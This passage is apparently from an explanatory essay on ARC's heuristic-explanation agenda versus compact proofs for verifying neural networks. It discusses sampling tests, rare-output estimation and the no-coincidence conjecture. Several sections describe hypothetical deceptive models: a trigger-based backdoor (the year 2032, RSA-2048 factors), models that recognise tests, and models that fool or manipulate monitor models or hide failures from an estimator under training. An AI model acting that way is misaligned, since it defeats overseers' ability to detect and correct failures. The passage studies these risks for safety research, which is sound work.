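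These are recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step. Each network keeps a short list of hidden values. When it reads a number, it multiplies the hidden values by one set of weights, adds the new number multiplied by another set, and applies ReLU. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Parameters | ARC's understanding |
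|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | Plausibly full |
| 3 | 4 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | Partial |

Under surprise accounting, a network is fully understood when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into the network. Competing with sampling is a more practical test because it doesn't require counting bits. A researcher can add random noise to the weights to create many versions of the network with different accuracies, then compare the errors of the mechanistic estimates with those of sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

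The test is hard to pass even when the network has only 432 parameters. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs give an estimate of the accuracy with a typical error of at most half a percentage point. A mechanistic method would have to match that error with no more computation. This is difficult because the network applies the same weights ten times in a row, which makes the hidden values depend on one another in complicated ways. ARC's partial account of the hidden units didn't yield a good enough estimate.

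This failure is more relevant to ARC's goal than the success with random MLPs. Cumulant propagation is accurate for those MLPs because they are wide and random. This network is neither, and nor are many of the mechanisms researchers want to understand. However, the failure shows only that particular researchers and methods did not succeed on one network. It doesn't refute the principle, which requires only that suitable advice exists.

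### Inputs from the real world

The results so far assume inputs with a simple mathematical distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot, and the share of requests for homework help can't be deduced from a network's weights. Winer accepts that developers must learn such facts from samples. The rule against extrapolating applies to the model because training may have selected weights that look good or even deceive people, while the input data hasn't been selected in this way.

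An estimator that uses sampled data may still do better than running each example through the network. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and the goal is to estimate how often an input exceeds 3. The true answer is 0.135%. Counting how many of 1,000 examples exceed 3 gives a typical error of 0.12 percentage points, almost as large as the answer. Using the same examples to estimate the mean, then calculating the probability from the bell curve's formula, reduces the error to about 0.014 points.

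The improvement comes from knowing the shape of the distribution. If real inputs contained more extreme values than a bell curve would, the second method could be badly wrong, but the count would still be unbiased. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

### Earlier work on rare outputs

ARC's interest in rare events predates the matching sampling principle. Gabriel Wu, who wrote the heuristic estimator for Max-of-K, and Jacob Hilton studied small language models with up to four layers. They tried to estimate the probability that a model would produce a particular token when that probability was too low for ordinary sampling to detect.

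They compared two approaches. Importance sampling looks for inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then corrects for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and uses it to estimate the chance of an extreme value. Wu and colleagues note that the second approach shares features with their own estimates of rare events. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling in the language models. Importance sampling, which still depends on running the model on chosen inputs, was the more accurate of the two.

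## Whether the two approaches compete or complement each other

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations compete as long-term plans for verifying large networks, but a researcher can use both on the same network. ARC's case against proof as the long-term goal rests on three claims:

1. Safety depends on how a model behaves on inputs that nobody has sampled.
2. Worst-case proofs about large networks will be vacuous.
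3. It is safe to assume that a network has no further structure once someone has searched for it thoroughly.

Gross accepts that useful proofs are unlikely for large networks as developers train them today, but he thinks they may be possible if developers are willing to change the networks. The claim about structure is the most doubtful of the three.

### Inputs that nobody has sampled

A model can behave well in every test and still fail after release, when it receives different inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The failure would be very rare on today's inputs but common in 2032. Developers could write test inputs that appear to come from 2032 only if they had thought of that trigger, and even then the model might detect that the inputs were fake.

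Proofs and heuristic explanations would both address this by reasoning from the weights, but neither is necessarily the best available tool. In ARC's tests on small language models, searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from activations. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, guesses that ordinary safety methods have a 20–30% chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he describes ARC's research as a backup plan for that case.

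### Proofs about large networks

ARC expects proofs about large networks to be vacuous because a proof must bound every interaction between a network's parts, including structureless noise. In 2024, ARC pointed to the Max-of-K results, where the bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter. That was weak evidence about large networks, since less computation usually gives a looser bound on any network. The vacuous whole-model bounds from crosscoders are better evidence because they concern a language model.

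Gross agrees about models as they are. When Filan asked him whether to expect compact proofs about GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1, he said that realistically we should expect only nearly brute-force proofs that merge a few almost identical inputs. He thought DeepSeek-V3 might be somewhat easier, because it uses only about 40 billion of its 600 to 700 billion parameters on each token. That would make a brute-force proof about 16 times shorter, which hardly matters when there are so many possible inputs.

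He disagrees with ARC about models that developers change to prove things about them. He thinks developers might accept the drawbacks of altering a model until it matches a partial interpretation when the stakes are extremely high. He sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs in that case, though he expects it to take a lot of work. Retraining might remove the incidental interactions that a proof has to bound, which would weaken ARC's objection, but nobody has yet done this for a language model.

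### Structure that the search missed

ARC assumes by default that parts of a network are unrelated, and relies on a thorough search to find the exceptions. If the search misses a connection, the true rate of a disaster could be a trillion times the estimate, as in the earlier example of three one-in-a-million conditions. A test on 10,000 random inputs would probably find no disasters.

A prover who knew only how often each condition occurs could prove only that the conditions occur together at most one time in a million. That bound is far too pessimistic if the conditions are unrelated, but it holds even if they are related. Hidden structure can't invalidate a proof, because the prover has to assume the worst about anything they don't understand, but it can make an estimate wrong without any sign of the error.

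Someone might also hide structure deliberately. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account of its agenda, Winer concedes that analysing the finished weights could be hopeless if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way.

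A prover would also fail on an obfuscated network, and the loose bound would make the failure visible. But provers also get loose bounds for harmless networks, so a loose bound would be little use as a warning.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC trusts the search mainly because it expects all surprising behaviour to have an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Likewise, if a trained network performs far better than a random one, something in its structure should explain why.

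ARC turned this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits where every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If a circuit behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, the chance that it has the property is therefore about

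(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about 1,024 of the roughly one million inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with the property almost certainly has it for a reason, such as that it flips every bit, which turns zeros at the end into ones.

ARC conjectures that a fast program could check such reasons, given a circuit and a short piece of advice about its structure. For every circuit with the property, some advice must make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so.

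A proof checker would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property. Under that stricter rule, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that every logic puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this. If they are right, some circuits have the property but no short proof of it, and in that sense proof can be too strict a standard. However, those circuits needn't resemble trained networks.

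The looser rule allows mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no apparent pattern. Such a circuit has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having the property. The program must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, but it may have no way to tell them from the others, so ARC thinks the program will inevitably accept some that don't. Even if the conjecture is true, then, an accepted argument would make a network's good behaviour plausible but not certain.

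ARC suspects that nobody could prove the conjecture even if it is true, and says it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. A later post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which gives critics more ways to attack it without adding evidence that it is true.

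David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, doubts the principle even for ordinary mathematics. The most worrying case was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that grids of +1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it.

### Watching structure form during training

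An explanation may exist but be impossible to find in the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. In the plan Winer describes, software would convert these records into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the likely inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability, without needing an example of the failure.

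Training a model to lower the estimate makes missed structure more dangerous, because the training would also favour changes that hide failures from the estimator. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during such training, and nobody has built one for a trained language model.

Winer suspects that the best record of a network's structure may resemble a recipe for producing it. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned without a set of training examples, so in principle a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specifies the whole trained network. But running that program means repeating the training, so a useful explanation might also include longer programs that run faster.

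The heuristic approach requires access to the model's training from the start. Matolcsi warns that this could make the plan unworkable if a company keeps building on a base model it trained years earlier, unless the company agrees to train a new one from scratch. Compact proofs don't have this problem, because they depend only on the final weights.

ARC also lacks a worked example, because Winer admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires advice about structure. ARC therefore hopes, but hasn't shown, that after a thorough search it is safe to assume there is nothing left to find.

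### Facts that a network can't explain

Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts whose explanation lies outside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nobody can deduce from its weights, so an explanation has to include the pairing as a brute fact about the training data. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it won't help us detect a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests.

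When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was for an automated search with limited compute to explain the most important things first. Matolcsi saw no way to define what was important. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for deeper explanations might run out of compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before finding anything relevant to deception.

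Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, conceded part of this objection. He had wanted to develop a formal way of explaining networks first and thought this would be useful in itself. After discussing the objection with others, he agreed that ARC couldn't avoid the problem in any realistic application, because the models that raise safety concerns learn from real data. He still expected the problem to become easier once ARC had a clear notion of explanation.

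In 2026, Christiano described a bolder aim for ARC, which is now to explain everything that follows from computation alone and take only facts about the input data as given. For example, an estimator should be able to calculate how much less often a chess model beats a particular opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would. The search for an explanation would no longer involve choosing what to explain. The explanation would be about as large as the network and cover all its learned structure, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

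Christiano also proposed distinguishing Matolcsi's two examples by their complexity. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes few parameters to represent. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts about the data wouldn't include it among them.

This is a good answer in principle, but it makes the goal much more ambitious. ARC's researchers only partially understand one purely algorithmic network with 432 parameters, and Christiano now aims to explain networks with a trillion parameters. He also fully accepted one of Matolcsi's objections, that if an AI system builds another to do its job, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new one will be safe.

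ARC's researchers usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of working. Matolcsi put the chance at about zero, but thought ARC might discover useful techniques along the way. In 2026, Christiano gave the most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He thought that if the plan was going to fail, ARC might well find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Proving some parts and estimating the rest

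Gross suggested to Filan that researchers could combine the two approaches by proving what they can about the structured parts of a network, then using sampling or default assumptions for the parts that look random.

Suppose a prover shows that on 95% of inputs, the network's answer is right as long as a thousand small leftover terms add up to between −1 and 1. If these are the independent ±0.01 terms from the earlier example, that condition fails on at most 1.4% of inputs, so the accuracy is at least 93.6%. This figure is only as reliable as the assumption of independence, but readers can see exactly where that assumption is used. The main risk is that any hidden connection between terms would probably be in the part that looks random, which is where independence is assumed.

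Gross said this was his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. Part of it conflicts with ARC's rules, because sampling some entries of a matrix to estimate the rest isn't mechanistic. But ARC's framework does allow proofs, which a heuristic estimator can take as arguments.

Proofs and estimates can also check each other. If an estimate puts a network's accuracy at 99% and a proof guarantees at least 91%, the estimate is at most 8 points too high. This check is useless for a large network if the only available bound is 0%.

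### Choosing what to bound

Both approaches need someone to choose the right quantity. A network's accuracy doesn't reveal whether its errors are trivial or disastrous. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines a more relevant target:

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here M is the model, D is the distribution of inputs, and C is a program that returns 1 if an output has a chosen property, such as being catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center suggests building C from a group of AI models that investigate each output carefully, but concedes that a smarter model could fool them. In that case, even a proof that C rarely returns 1 would not show that catastrophic outputs are rare.

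The choice of distribution can also hide a catastrophic failure. Matolcsi recalls Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A random guess at one of the factors has about a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being right. The estimated risk would therefore be negligible on almost any distribution that developers could write in advance, even though someone may well factor the number one day. Training the model to lower such a tiny estimate probably wouldn't remove the behaviour. Nobody could prove that this model is safe on every input, because it misbehaves when given the factors.

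Filan raised the same problem with Gross, asking how a bound on a model's average performance would help with rare disasters or with outputs that only look good. Gross replied that the choice of property matters less when the proof is short. It could be worth proving even a weak property, for example that another AI model judges the outputs to be safe. A short enough proof would reveal which parts of the model lead to that verdict, and he hopes the same parts matter for real safety. The proof might show whether the outputs look good because they are good or because the model manipulates whoever judges them.

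To cover rare inputs, Gross would prove the property for all sequences up to a given length, not just typical ones. Filan pointed out that this makes the proof harder. Filan also became more pessimistic about getting a compact proof because he came to think one would be so powerful, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

People may learn less from heuristic explanations than from compact proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that a heuristic explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An estimate that relies on default assumptions also can't certify the worst case. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of ARC's agenda, is more optimistic and predicts that heuristic explanations will lead to alignment methods that are "human-legible and worst-case certified".

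Gross also gave an example of how a modest theorem can rule out a whole class of attacks. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code through the browser could make it print, so the proof implies that no attacker can do this. Showing that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't be enough, because an attacker would deliberately cause the rare case. This is a strong reason to prefer proof where it is possible, but it applies only to proofs that something never happens. A compact proof that a network is 95% accurate doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting the inputs the network gets wrong.

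For guarantees about behaviour, Gross would usually rather prove things about an AI system's outputs than about the system itself. A general model could write a simpler program for a critical task, and people would deploy that program only with a proof that it was safe. Filan objected that some critical jobs, such as landing aircraft, still need pilots because programs that do them well are hard to write. Gross accepted that some high-stakes tasks might need more complicated systems, which would be harder to prove things about.

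ARC has not settled what its estimates should measure either. Winer calls this the most neglected part of its agenda. One difficulty is rewarding a model for improving the world, as the user eventually judges it, without also rewarding the model for influencing that judgement.
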